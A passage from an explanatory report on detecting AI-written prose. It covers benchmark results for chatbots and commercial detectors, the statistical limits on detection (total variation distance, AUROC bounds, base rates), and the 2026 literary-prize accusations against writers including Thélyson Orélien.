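| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 81.2 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.6 | 93.7 |
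| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 79.6 | 93.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 98.7 | 76.0 | 95.1 | 61.9 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6 | 56.0 | 89.5 | 53.4 | 71.1 |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 96.5 | not scored | 97.5 (three cases) |

The second gives the percentage for which they correctly identified who had the ideas. IdeaLens is a classifier trained for that purpose.

| System | Human prose, human ideas | Human prose, AI ideas | AI prose, AI ideas | AI prose, human ideas | Average |
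|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 89.2 | 99.3 | 96.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100.0 | 72.0 | 91.3 | 96.6 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 98.0 | 88.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 99.6 | 40.0 | 85.4 | 89.5 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86.5 | 58.0 | 82.2 | 65.0 | 72.9 |
| IdeaLens | 100.0 | 68.0 | 83.8 | 93.4 | 86.3 |

Kimi and DeepSeek, open-weight models that anyone can download, trail the private models by a wide margin. The figures for AI ideas in human prose come from only 50 stories in a single dataset, so each story accounts for two percentage points.

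The systems from the leading companies rarely flagged human writing as machine-written. Out of 9,687 fully human English documents, Pangram 4.1 flagged none for its prose and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about one in a thousand, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about one in 47. The researchers had first removed 2,002 human documents, including everything not in English, because they suspected that these contained machine translation or other machine text. That was a reasonable precaution, but it means these rates are for clean English text.

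Accuracy has risen steeply since 2024, closely in step with the models' general abilities. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o correctly judged both the prose and the ideas in 27% of the sample. GPT-5.2 did so for 59% at the end of 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 91% in November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol is also cheaper than Pangram 4.1, costing about $27 per thousand documents compared with about $376.

The models may have already seen these public datasets in training, but on 200 stories from after the training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes relied on a bad clue, arguing that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it made that argument about AI prose that expressed human ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. But changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered very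 few of its verdicts.

Among the prose samples, every system had the most trouble with human ideas in AI prose, partly because of how the benchmarks label texts. They count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one benchmark changed a median of only 2% of the words. A detector that calls such a text human is marked wrong, though many editors would agree with it. Pangram allows more editing before it counts a text as AI prose, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on this group.

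Two of the study's twelve authors have ties to Pangram. Bradley Emi works there, and Russell co-wrote its technical report. The company also let the project use its detector for free. However, the main result hardly favors Pangram, since it shows that general chatbots can do the same job for less money.

### Why software can separate texts that readers cannot

Software can detect machine-written prose by adding up small habits of wording, most of which make a text neither better nor worse. It does not have to judge whether a story is clear, moving or well made, as a reader does.

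Suppose a model chooses "began to" over the equally good "started to" 55% of the time, and people do so 45% of the time. Guessing "machine" whenever "began to" appears would be right 55% of the time for a single choice. Going by whichever phrasing is more common would be right about 84% of the time with 100 choices, about 98% with 400, and more than 99.9% with 1,000. Real choices depend on one another, so the evidence builds up more slowly, but a short story contains thousands of words, and a detector can use many kinds of choice at once. In the StoryScope tests, a program that used only the frequencies of 5,000 terms scored 99.7 out of 100 on whole stories, although its developers had trained it on stories by the same five models.

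*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) used short stories from The New Yorker and from workshops for skilled writers. At each point in a story, Sui gave a language model the text so far and compared the writer's next sentence with a continuation of equal length by the model. Across 28 models, the writers' sentences had two to four times the surprisal of the models' own. The gap was wider for the New Yorker stories than for the workshop stories, and wider for models trained further to follow instructions than for their base versions.

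A model assigns high probability to its own sentences, which inflates the ratio. Sui therefore relied mainly on measures that subtract how predictable the words are without the story so far. Those also showed a gap, which a detector can use along with other differences. Sui found that more surprising passages tended to get higher quality scores, up to a point. General readers do not seem to miss the surprise much, since they often preferred the smoother machine stories.

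### Where detection breaks down

Short texts contain too few choices of wording for a detector to combine into strong evidence. Pangram (2025) gives the example of "delve", which is nearly 15 times as common in machine writing as in human writing, but which any person may use. The company set a minimum of 50 words. Jabarian and Imas tested passages shorter than that and found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of them, depending on genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Originality.ai rejected some of them as too short. Any score for a haiku or a single paragraph from a novel is therefore weak evidence.

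In a document of mixed authorship, Pangram's label for a sentence can depend on the sentences around it, because the program scores long documents in segments. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), drawing on exploratory, unsystematic trials of Pangram 4.1, questions whether anyone can interpret a detector's output without considering context. Weaker general-purpose models do badly when human text is gradually turned into AI text. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (2026) made this change in eight steps. On news, the accuracy of Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model, fell from 92% on the originals to 27% after the last step.

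Classifiers can fail on new models, which write differently from the ones they learned from. RoBERTa's collapse is the extreme case. In 2024, Pangram caught at least 99.6% of texts from seven models it had not seen in training, but the company still had to improve version 3.3's detection of Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4. New models also make false positive rates harder to measure, because it becomes harder to find texts that are certainly human. Desai and colleagues found that leading models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of recent news articles that Pangram considered human, and could not tell whether these were mistakes or the work of newer models.

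Detection is also weaker in languages other than English. On one set of non-English machine texts, Pangram 4 caught 71%, and the free detector in the same study caught 36%. Translation can also cause false alarms. Among human-written academic texts, Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.02% of those in English and 0.17% of those that had been through Google Translate.

Detectors differ most on machine-written text that has been reworded to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas ran their machine passages through a commercial tool that does this. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, and Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram still caught nearly all the long ones. The company claims that Pangram 4 has a detection rate of 98.83% across 13 such tools, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per* (2026).

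Imitating a particular writer evades detection more effectively, at least in some genres. When Epoch AI's researchers gave models a few passages by an author to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of the results, counting a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. It missed none of the texts the same models wrote from a plain request. Nearly all the misses were in scientific writing, where 25% of the texts went undetected, compared with 1% in fiction. Fine-tuning a model on a novelist's complete works was much more effective in the experiment with fifty authors, where an earlier version of Pangram flagged only 3% of the passages.

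## The mathematical limit on detection from the text alone

A better detector might catch the fine-tuned passages that Pangram missed, or those passages might be so close to the novelists' own prose that no program could distinguish the two. Which is true depends on how far apart the two sources of text are. Probability theory has a measure of that distance, and it limits how accurate any possible detector can be.

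### How far apart two sources are

Suppose a magazine receives ghost stories that all open in one of four ways, and that people and a certain model use each opening at different rates.

| Opening | Human stories | Machine stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| A house | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| A letter | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Dialogue | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

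The *total variation distance* (TV) between the two sources is half the sum of the differences, here half of 60 points, or 0.30. If *H*(*x*) and *M*(*x*) are the probabilities that a person and the model produce the text *x*, then

TV = ½ × the sum over all *x* of |*H*(*x*) − *M*(*x*)|

Halving corrects for double counting, since any share the model adds to one opening has to come from another. TV is 0 when the two sources are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 when no text could come from both.

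TV is also the largest gap between the two sources on any group of texts. The model opens with the weather or a house in 80% of its stories and people do so in 50% of theirs, a gap of 0.30, and no other grouping of the openings gives a larger one. A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a group of texts, namely those it flags, so the same limit applies:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

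An editor who flagged every weather and house opening would catch 80% of the machine stories and wrongly flag 50% of the human ones. If she received equal numbers of each, she would be wrong 35% of the time. Schnell shows that the lowest possible average error for two equally common sources is (1 − TV)/2, which is 35% here, so no other rule based on openings could do better.

### The bound on AUROC

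Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this inequality into a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The bound follows from the geometry of AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate in a square with sides of length 1. The detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, so the curve cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees until it meets the top. The part of the square above that line is a right-angled triangle whose two short sides both measure 1 − TV. Its area is (1 − TV)²/2, so AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2.

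With a TV of 0.1, the triangle's short sides are each 0.9 and its area is 0.405, so no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. For an AUROC of 0.9, the triangle's area can be at most 0.1, which requires a TV of at least about 0.55.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% |
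| 0.55 | 0.899 | 56% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

A school can catch 90% of AI-generated essays while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI essays is at least 0.89, as Sadasivan and colleagues point out.

These figures are upper bounds, and the best detector may fall well short of them. In the ghost-story example, the bound on AUROC is 0.755, but the best rule reaches only 0.67. At a false positive rate of 1%, the bound would allow the editor a detection rate of 31%, but she could achieve less than 2%. Even the most suspicious opening, the weather, is only five-thirds as common in machine stories as in human ones, so her detection rate can be at most five-thirds of her false positive rate.

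John Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected that a program's "random" draws come from a number generator that starts from a short seed, so a model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. Strictly speaking, that puts TV close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector could exploit this only by working out the seed, which is computationally infeasible. They prove that the bound still holds, with a negligible correction, for any detector that runs in a reasonable time.

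### Whether better models are closer to people

The bound applies to any two sources, so it cannot show how close real models are to real writers. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore assume that more advanced models have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human writing. They tested this assumption on four sizes of GPT-2. There are far too many possible texts to compare one by one, so they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group, and compared the resulting sequences with those from human web text. The distance was smaller for larger models.

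That is weak evidence about current chatbots. Merging tokens into groups hides differences, so the method can only understate the distance. GPT-2 also lacked the further training that chatbots get. A model's writing can improve without becoming more typical, and in Sui's study further training was associated with a wider surprisal gap.

Measured accuracy is more informative, because a working detector sets a minimum for TV. By the inequality above, TV is at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed at most 2.7% of the machine ones, so TV was at least about 0.97 for those texts.

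A detector's failure does not set a maximum on TV, because another detector might succeed. Pangram's 3% detection rate on the fine-tuned passages is consistent with a small TV, but also with a large TV if Pangram misses the differences.

The distance also depends on how someone produced the text. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of a set of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. They also caught fewer than 4% of machine-rewritten abstracts that had been reworded again to look human, though both catch nearly all unaltered machine text.

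### What more text can do

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the pessimistic reading of the bound assumes a single sample. If two sources differ at all, the TV between collections of independent samples from them rises towards 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single samples, so halving that distance means a detector needs about four times as much text.

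Suppose that 60% of machine paragraphs and 40% of human ones end on a moral. On that feature alone, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, and guessing "machine" when a paragraph ends on a moral and "human" when it doesn't is right 60% of the time. Taking the majority of these guesses over 25 independent paragraphs from the same source is right about 85% of the time, and over 101 paragraphs about 98%. If the shares were 55% and 45%, TV would be 0.1, and reaching 85% would take about 100 paragraphs.

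Chakraborty and colleagues saw the same trend with existing detectors. For passages based on news and Wikipedia articles, AUROC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with length.

The weak point is the assumption that paragraphs are independent. Paragraphs in a story share a writer, a subject and a narrator, and a writer who ends one paragraph on a moral will probably do it again. In the extreme case, 40% of people end every paragraph that way and the rest never do, while the model does it in every paragraph of 60% of its stories and never in the others. Paragraphs after the first then add no evidence, and a detector that reads 25 of them is still right only 60% of the time.

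In real writing, paragraphs are partly correlated. If the correlation were 0.1, the usual statistical correction would count 25 paragraphs as about seven independent ones, and a majority vote would be right about 70% of the time. On this feature alone, accuracy would stay below 75% however long the story was. More generally, Schnell points out that a longer text can never make the best possible detector worse, but the detector's error is not guaranteed to shrink to zero.

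Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent text, in which the amount of text needed grows with the strength of the dependence. It assumes that a document divides into blocks, such as topics, that are independent of one another. That may be reasonable for a social media account that posts about many things, but a short story by one person on one subject may be a single block.

Separate documents by the same writer are closer to independent samples. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained a program to rewrite machine text so that it avoided detection and matched a particular person's style, using 16 samples of that person's writing. None of the nine detectors they tested could reliably tell a single rewritten text from human writing. Averaging a detector's scores over multiple documents made the difference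 detectable again, which took about five blog posts or about 50 Reddit comments.

Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that schools, journals and online platforms already hold many samples from each writer and should judge them together. This works best if the writer produced all the samples in the same way. If a novelist used a model for one story out of twenty, the average across all twenty would still look nearly human. The method also doesn't help a prize jury with a single anonymous entry, because the jury has no other samples from that writer.

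### A family of writers

This analysis assumes that all human writing comes from one distribution. Schnell objects that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on the fifteenth version of a paragraph and a scientist writing in a second language do not share one. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers a university that receives one essay from a student whose normal writing it has never studied. The hypothesis that a person wrote the essay then covers a family of distributions, one for each possible writer, and the inequality applies to each separately. A detector therefore wrongly flags a given writer at a rate of at least its detection rate minus the TV between that writer's distribution and the model's.

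An average over all writers can hide this. If 99 of 100 writers only produce texts that the model never would, and the last writes exactly as the model does, the total variation distance between their pooled writing and the model's is 0.99. A detector that catches every machine text could then have an overall false positive rate of 1% while flagging everything the last writer wrote.

Garland derives two limits from the inequality and gives an example of each. In the first, 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of the model, and a detector catches 80% of machine essays. Each of those students faces a false positive rate of at least 75%, so the average over all students is at least 7.5%, or about 750 false flags among 10,000 honest essays. In the second, a university promises every student a false positive rate of at most 1%, and the student closest to the model is at a TV of 0.05. The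 university's detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

Garland's logic is sound, but the inputs are invented, chosen to reproduce the false positive rates of 10% to 20% in earlier studies. Garland acknowledges that nobody has measured how many students write as much like a model as the inputs assume. The case that the inputs are realistic rests partly on a 2023 test in which seven detectors flagged 61.3% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers, and partly on total variation estimates for old models.

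Applying those estimates to individual students is also a mistake, because it treats the distance between the model and everyone's pooled writing as a maximum for individual distances. The pooled distance can't exceed the average of the individual distances, as a remark in Garland's own appendix implies, but individual distances can be larger. If half of all writers always opened with the weather and the other half always opened with dialogue, a model that alternated between the two would match them as a group, yet its TV from each writer would be 0.5.

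More recent evidence suggests that few people write so much like a model, at least in one setting. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. It flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and the researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants. If Garland's figures had held for these applicants, GPTZero should have flagged at least 7.5% of their essays. This assumes that it catches most machine-written essays of this kind, as it did with other genres in Jabarian and Imas's test.

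Even with a near-zero average, the program could flag a rare applicant every time. Personal statements may also be an easy case, because applicants have different lives to write about. Garland expects human and model writing to overlap more on constrained tasks, such as a 500-word summary of a set article, where there is less room to differ. By the same reasoning, a limerick on a set theme should be harder to judge than a novel.

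### The claim that detection is impossible

Critics of detection software sometimes call the task mathematically impossible. The subtitle of Ganie's *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) applies that phrase to "perfect" detection. The argument uses the error formula (1 − TV)/2. As a model's output approaches human writing, TV approaches 0 and the lowest possible error rate approaches one half, which is no better than guessing. Ganie also proposes an inequality modelled on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, in which greater certainty about style requires less certainty about content. Ganie posits this inequality as an analogy, so the case for impossibility has to rest on the error formula.

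The word "perfect" makes the claim true but weak. Zero error requires a TV of exactly 1, which Schnell describes as separate worlds of writing, where neither source could produce any text that the other might. Ordinary prose will never meet that condition. But a TV of 0.97, the minimum that Pangram's results imply for unaltered machine text, would allow an average error as low as 1.5%.

The stronger claim, that detectors must end up guessing, depends on models converging on human writing, and Ganie's statement of the result includes that condition. The argument for expecting convergence is that training minimises the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between people and the model, which is the average extra surprisal of human text under the model compared with a perfect copy of the human source. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that the total variation distance (TV) is small whenever this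 divergence is small.

The divergence of a whole text, however, is the sum of the divergences of its tokens, so small differences add up. To guarantee a TV below 0.1, the total has to be under about 0.03 bits. In a story of 1,000 tokens, that is an average of 0.00003 bits per token, whereas even an easily predicted word may carry a full bit of surprisal. A larger divergence does not prove that detection is possible, since the inequality only gives an upper bound on TV. But this argument applies to long texts only if the model matches human writing almost exactly.

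This limit is stricter when someone fine-tunes a model on one author, rewords its output or asks for only a few lines, and looser when a detector has more text or several documents by the same writer. Current detectors are far from reaching it when a chatbot writes a story of ordinary length from a plain request.

### Where the limit is absolute

Another limit stays the same however many samples a detector has. Suppose a student has a model write a story and copies it out by hand, word for word, while a classmate pastes the same story straight from the chat window. The two submissions contain identical words, so every test of the words gives them identical results. The TV between copying and pasting is exactly 0, and the best AUROC is 0.5. Chakraborty and colleagues' reply does not help here because it requires some difference between the two, and collecting more copied stories would not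 create one.

A good detector could still correctly identify the wording as a model's, but it could not show what either student did, such as whether one spent an evening going over the sentences and the other never read them.

The same holds when the histories differ in a more important way. The model that turned Rosa's outline into 3,000 words could, with some tiny probability, have written the same words in response to "write me a story about a smuggler". The plot would then be the model's rather than mostly hers, but any score of human contribution based only on the finished text would be the same. A reader could make a reasonable guess, because a model is much more likely to produce that particular plot when it has her outline, but would need the outline or the chat log to know.

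## What a detector's flag proves about one writer

People usually accuse a writer of using AI before they have seen an outline or a chat log. When a detector flags a story, the chance that the accusation is true depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common machine writing is among the works people check. Readers consider only the published accuracy. If few of those works are machine-written, a detector that wrongly flags only one human text in 200 can still be wrong about a third of the texts it flags.

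### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a prize receives 10,000 short stories and models wrote 100 of them. The *base rate*, the share of machine-written texts in the pool, is 1%. A detector with a 97% detection rate flags 97 of the 100. If its false positive rate is 0.01%, it also flags about one of the 9,900 human stories, so about 99% of its flags are correct. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it flags about 50 human stories, and only 97 of its 147 flags, or 66%, are correct.

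With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged text is machine-written is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The top line is the share of all texts that are machine-written and flagged, and the bottom line is the share of all texts that are flagged.

The two false positive rates in this example almost exactly match those of Pangram 3.3 on long creative writing and on poetry. In a pool with a 1% base rate, its flag would leave little doubt that a novella was AI-generated, but a good deal of doubt about a poem. The table shows how this doubt changes with the pool, for a detection rate of 97%.

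| Base rate | Flag is correct, if the false positive rate is 0.01% | Flag is correct, if the false positive rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 16% |
| 1% | 99% | 66% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Nobody knows the base rate of machine-written entries to a literary prize, so it helps to separate the detector's evidence from its user's assumption about that rate. The *likelihood ratio* is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. It measures how many times more likely a flag is if a model wrote the text than if a person did. Here it is 9,700 for the lower false positive rate and 194 for the higher one. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. At a 1% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 99 and become about 98 to 1 with the lower false positive rate, or about 2 to 1 with the higher one. A critic who thinks 5% of prize entries are machine-written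 and one who thinks 0.1% are can agree on the ratio of 194 and still put the probability that a model wrote a flagged entry at 91% and 16%, respectively.

A clean result has a likelihood ratio too. If a detector catches 97% of machine-written text, that ratio is about 0.03, so a clean result cuts the odds of machine writing to about a thirtieth of what they were. Pangram caught only 3% of passages from the models that Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned on single authors. For those models the ratio is about 0.97, so a clean result barely changes the odds.

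Further evidence multiplies the odds again only if it is independent of the first. A reader who dislikes descriptions in threes and a program that learned from chatbot prose may both be reacting to the same habits, and counting both would then count the same evidence twice. Two detectors with a common origin can have the same problem. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tested Pangram's commercial program alongside a free version and concluded that their errors were too closely correlated for one to serve as an independent check on the other.

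### When only the hits come out

At the prices Desai and colleagues paid, running 10,000 documents through a leading chatbot costs about $270. Suppose a blogger checks 10,000 stories, all written by people, with a detector whose false positive rate is one in 10,000. The chance of at least one false flag is 63%. If the blogger publishes only a flagged story and cites that false positive rate, it sounds as though the odds against the author are 10,000 to one, even though the blogger would probably have found such a story if every author had been honest.

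Selective publication does not change the likelihood ratio, but it misleads readers about the odds before the test. Those are the odds for the whole pool the blogger searched, and they may be far lower than the odds for an author whom people already had other reasons to suspect. To judge the accusation, readers need to know how many works the blogger checked and how many the detector did not flag.

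Running one text through several detectors and reporting whichever flags it weakens the evidence. If five detectors err independently and each has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one flags a human-written story is about 2.5%. The likelihood ratio of a flag then falls from 194 to about 40.

### Errors on particular writers

The *f* in the formula should be the false positive rate for writers like the accused, which can be far from a published average. As Garland argued, each writer has their own distribution, and some are closer to the model's than others. If a program's false positive rate is 0.01% on average but 2% for some group, a flag on a member of that group is right only a third of the time at a 1% base rate.

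The best-known evidence of such a gap is the 2023 test Garland relied on, in which Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged most English-exam essays by non-native speakers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) lists traits that may explain the gap. Non-native speakers' writing and machine text both tend to have a less varied vocabulary, simpler sentences and more repetition. Detectors at the time mostly measured how predictable a text was, so they were bound to confuse the two.

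That result is weak evidence about the best current programs. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), Liang's study predates Pangram, and most later studies of Pangram found no false positives on non-native English. This is good news for non-native writers, but *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a lower false positive rate on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, so earlier versions must have made some errors of this kind. A test that finds no false positives in 300 essays is also compatible with a true rate of 1%, and at that rate only about half the flags in the prize example would be correct.

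Park and colleagues tried to separate the effect of language from other differences between groups of writers. They obtained 135,389 academic manuscripts from Wordvice, an editing company where one of them works. Each manuscript had two versions, a non-native speaker's original and a native speaker's edit of it. The company let its editors use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but did not let them use AI to rewrite anything. Any flag on a manuscript from 2018 to 2022 is therefore almost certainly a mistake. The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors, which did not include Pangram or GPTZero, at their default settings.

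On the same human manuscripts, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the oldest methods, which looks at how highly a model ranks each word. A native speaker's corrections lowered the rate from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE, a trained classifier, but raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker relative of DetectGPT. If the detectors had simply been penalising non-native English, the corrections should have lowered both rates. Scores moved further in either direction when the editor had changed more. The choice of detector made far more difference than the editing, and a writer who pays for an editor can't know whether that makes a false accusation more or less likely.

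### Texts that a model only polished

A flag can also correctly identify AI-generated wording but lead to the wrong conclusion about the writer. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* describes an experiment with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract, given only the abstract itself. They also had it write a new abstract from the full article.

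Pangram flagged none of the 2013–15 originals, 64% of the polished versions and 97% of the newly written ones. For 2023–25, it flagged 80% of the polished versions and 97% of the new ones. GPTZero flagged 38% of the polished versions for 2013–15 and 49% for 2023–25. The polishing went beyond grammar correction, since the instructions asked the model to rewrite the text and make at least some changes. Text that had only been spell-checked would presumably be flagged less often.

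These figures give a second likelihood ratio, which compares having a model write the abstract with having a model improve it. The ratio is 97/64, or about 1.5, for the older abstracts and about 1.2 for the recent ones. A flag therefore barely helps to tell these two uses apart, even though it multiplies the odds of AI involvement by hundreds or thousands. A student whose school permits polishing but forbids generation could be flagged for doing either.

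Pangram flagged 15% of the recent originals and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate ranged from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Theologians' ordinary style cannot fully explain the high rate in theology, because neither program flagged any abstract from a decade earlier. Many authors may have used a chatbot without mentioning it, or people who read chatbot prose every day may have begun to write like it, in which case some of the flags are new false positives. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers decline to call these flags errors. Undisclosed use seems more likely to be the main cause, because light rewriting by a model easily triggers a flag.

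Tests on old texts would miss any drift in human style towards the models', since a text from 2015 can't show how people write in 2026. Testing for that drift would take recent writing that people produced under supervision. For now, the abstracts give an upper limit on the effect. Even if every flag on a recent original were a false positive, Pangram's average false positive rate across these four fields would be 15%, though the rate in a single field such as theology could be higher. That would be far too high for a flag to serve as proof.

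### Two prizes in 2026

The two best-known accusations of the year ended in opposite decisions. The first was against Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, who won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", which Granta published. Dancey-Downs's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* quotes one of the story's more confusing lines, "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men". Many readers concluded that a machine had written the story. After what NPR calls a "human-centered" review, the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI. It then named him the overall winner. Granta decided not to enter any more publishing partnerships without editorial control.

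The second case concerned the Prix Goncourt, the most prestigious award in French literature. On 2 September the Académie Goncourt included *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die") in its first list of 16 novels. The book, by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, is about a man who flees gang violence in Haiti and reaches Canada. In mid-September an anonymous X account named "Balance ton Claude" accused Orélien of having AI write almost all of the novel.

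An analysis by Pangram supported the accusation. According to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), Max Spero of Pangram said the novel undoubtedly contained AI text, but that the result was statistical and carried some uncertainty. Léa Bory, a specialist in text analysis, suspected AI before she used a detector, because of the repeated turns of phrase, rhythms in threes and very uniform style. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* reports that different detection tools gave different results.

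On 25 September the Académie removed the novel. In a statement that Murua (2026) gives in English in *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*, the Académie called the book "in all likelihood largely the product of Artificial Intelligence". It cited the converging analyses of researchers and journalists, as well as plagiarism. Canadian journalists had just found that a column Orélien published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of an article in The Philippine Star, and that a 2010 novella of his contained phrases from a 1960 book. One member of the Académie, Pascal Bruckner, publicly opposed the removal.

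Orélien's original publisher, Éditions du Boréal in Montreal, at first stood by him. On 21 October it dropped him and announced that it would not reprint the novel. La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) quotes its explanation that AI had played a part in the writing, although he had repeatedly assured the company otherwise. The evidence this time came from his files. An outside analysis found AI tags in the metadata of some drafts, but Boréal still does not know how much AI he used, according to The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026). *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (Fabris, 2026) gives the same grounds for the decision. Orélien admits the earlier plagiarism and says he used AI for research. The day after the announcement he still insisted that he had written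 the book, according to RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026).

The Straits Times says that a detector found a "100% probability" of computer-generated text, but no program can calculate that probability from the text alone, because it also depends on how many such novels are machine-written. If 1% of them are, and Pangram's false positive rate for long creative writing applies, a flag is right about 99% of the time. So when the Académie acted, before anyone had reported on the files, "in all likelihood" was a fair reading of the flag. That assumes a false positive rate measured mostly on English holds for a Haitian author's French. "Largely" went further than the flag could support, because a novel that a person wrote and a model polished throughout might well have scored the same. The plagiarism is a reason to trust Orélien's denials less, but it is not evidence about who wrote this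 book.

Anyone weighing the original accusation would also want to know how many novels the anonymous account had tested before it named one. The second round avoided that problem by running all eight novels on the Goncourt's next list through Pangram 4, according to RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026), so nobody's suspicions decided which authors to test.

### Who gets checked

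NPR points out that the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were all nonwhite. Orélien called the campaign against him racially motivated. Samuel Fitoussi, a Le Figaro columnist who later admitted he was part of the group behind the anonymous account, said it wanted to defend human writing and was not motivated by the author's politics or the novel's subject. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize for African Writing, told NPR that anybody who pretends there is no bias "is just lying", and called it racism.

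The software may be more likely to flag what Black authors write, or people may be more likely to run Black authors' work through it. The second bias would do harm even if the software had none. Suppose critics check 10,000 human-written stories by Black writers and 1,000 by white writers, using a program with a 0.1% false positive rate for everyone. On average, they will falsely accuse ten Black writers and one white writer. White writers who did use a model would also be less likely to be caught.

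The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged nearly all of the story that won this year's Caine Prize. The award stood after the organisers examined the writer's drafts. Defending its article to NPR, the magazine said that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners fully human, and that it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that the program was right about the 26th. This does address the first charge. Most of those winners wrote before ChatGPT existed, so their stories are a fair test of how the program treats prizewinning African fiction. But the test is small, and a program with a false positive rate of up to about 11% could plausibly make no errors in 25 texts. The defence also doesn't meet the second charge, because testing every winner of one prize doesn't explain why critics were looking at that prize.

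### Estimating a share instead of judging a text

Doubts about individual verdicts matter much less to someone who only wants to know how much machine writing a market contains. The share of texts that a detector flags, *r*, is made up of correct flags and false ones, so *r* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*. Solving for the base rate gives

*b* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

A poor detector might catch 70% of machine-written texts and wrongly flag 10% of human ones. Run on 10,000 texts, 2,000 of them machine-written, it would flag 1,400 machine texts and 800 human ones. More than a third of its flags would be false, so nobody should lose a contract over one. But the formula for estimating the machine-written share of all the texts gives (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is exactly right. With a random sample of this size, chance would typically move the estimate by no more than about 1.4 percentage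 points either way.

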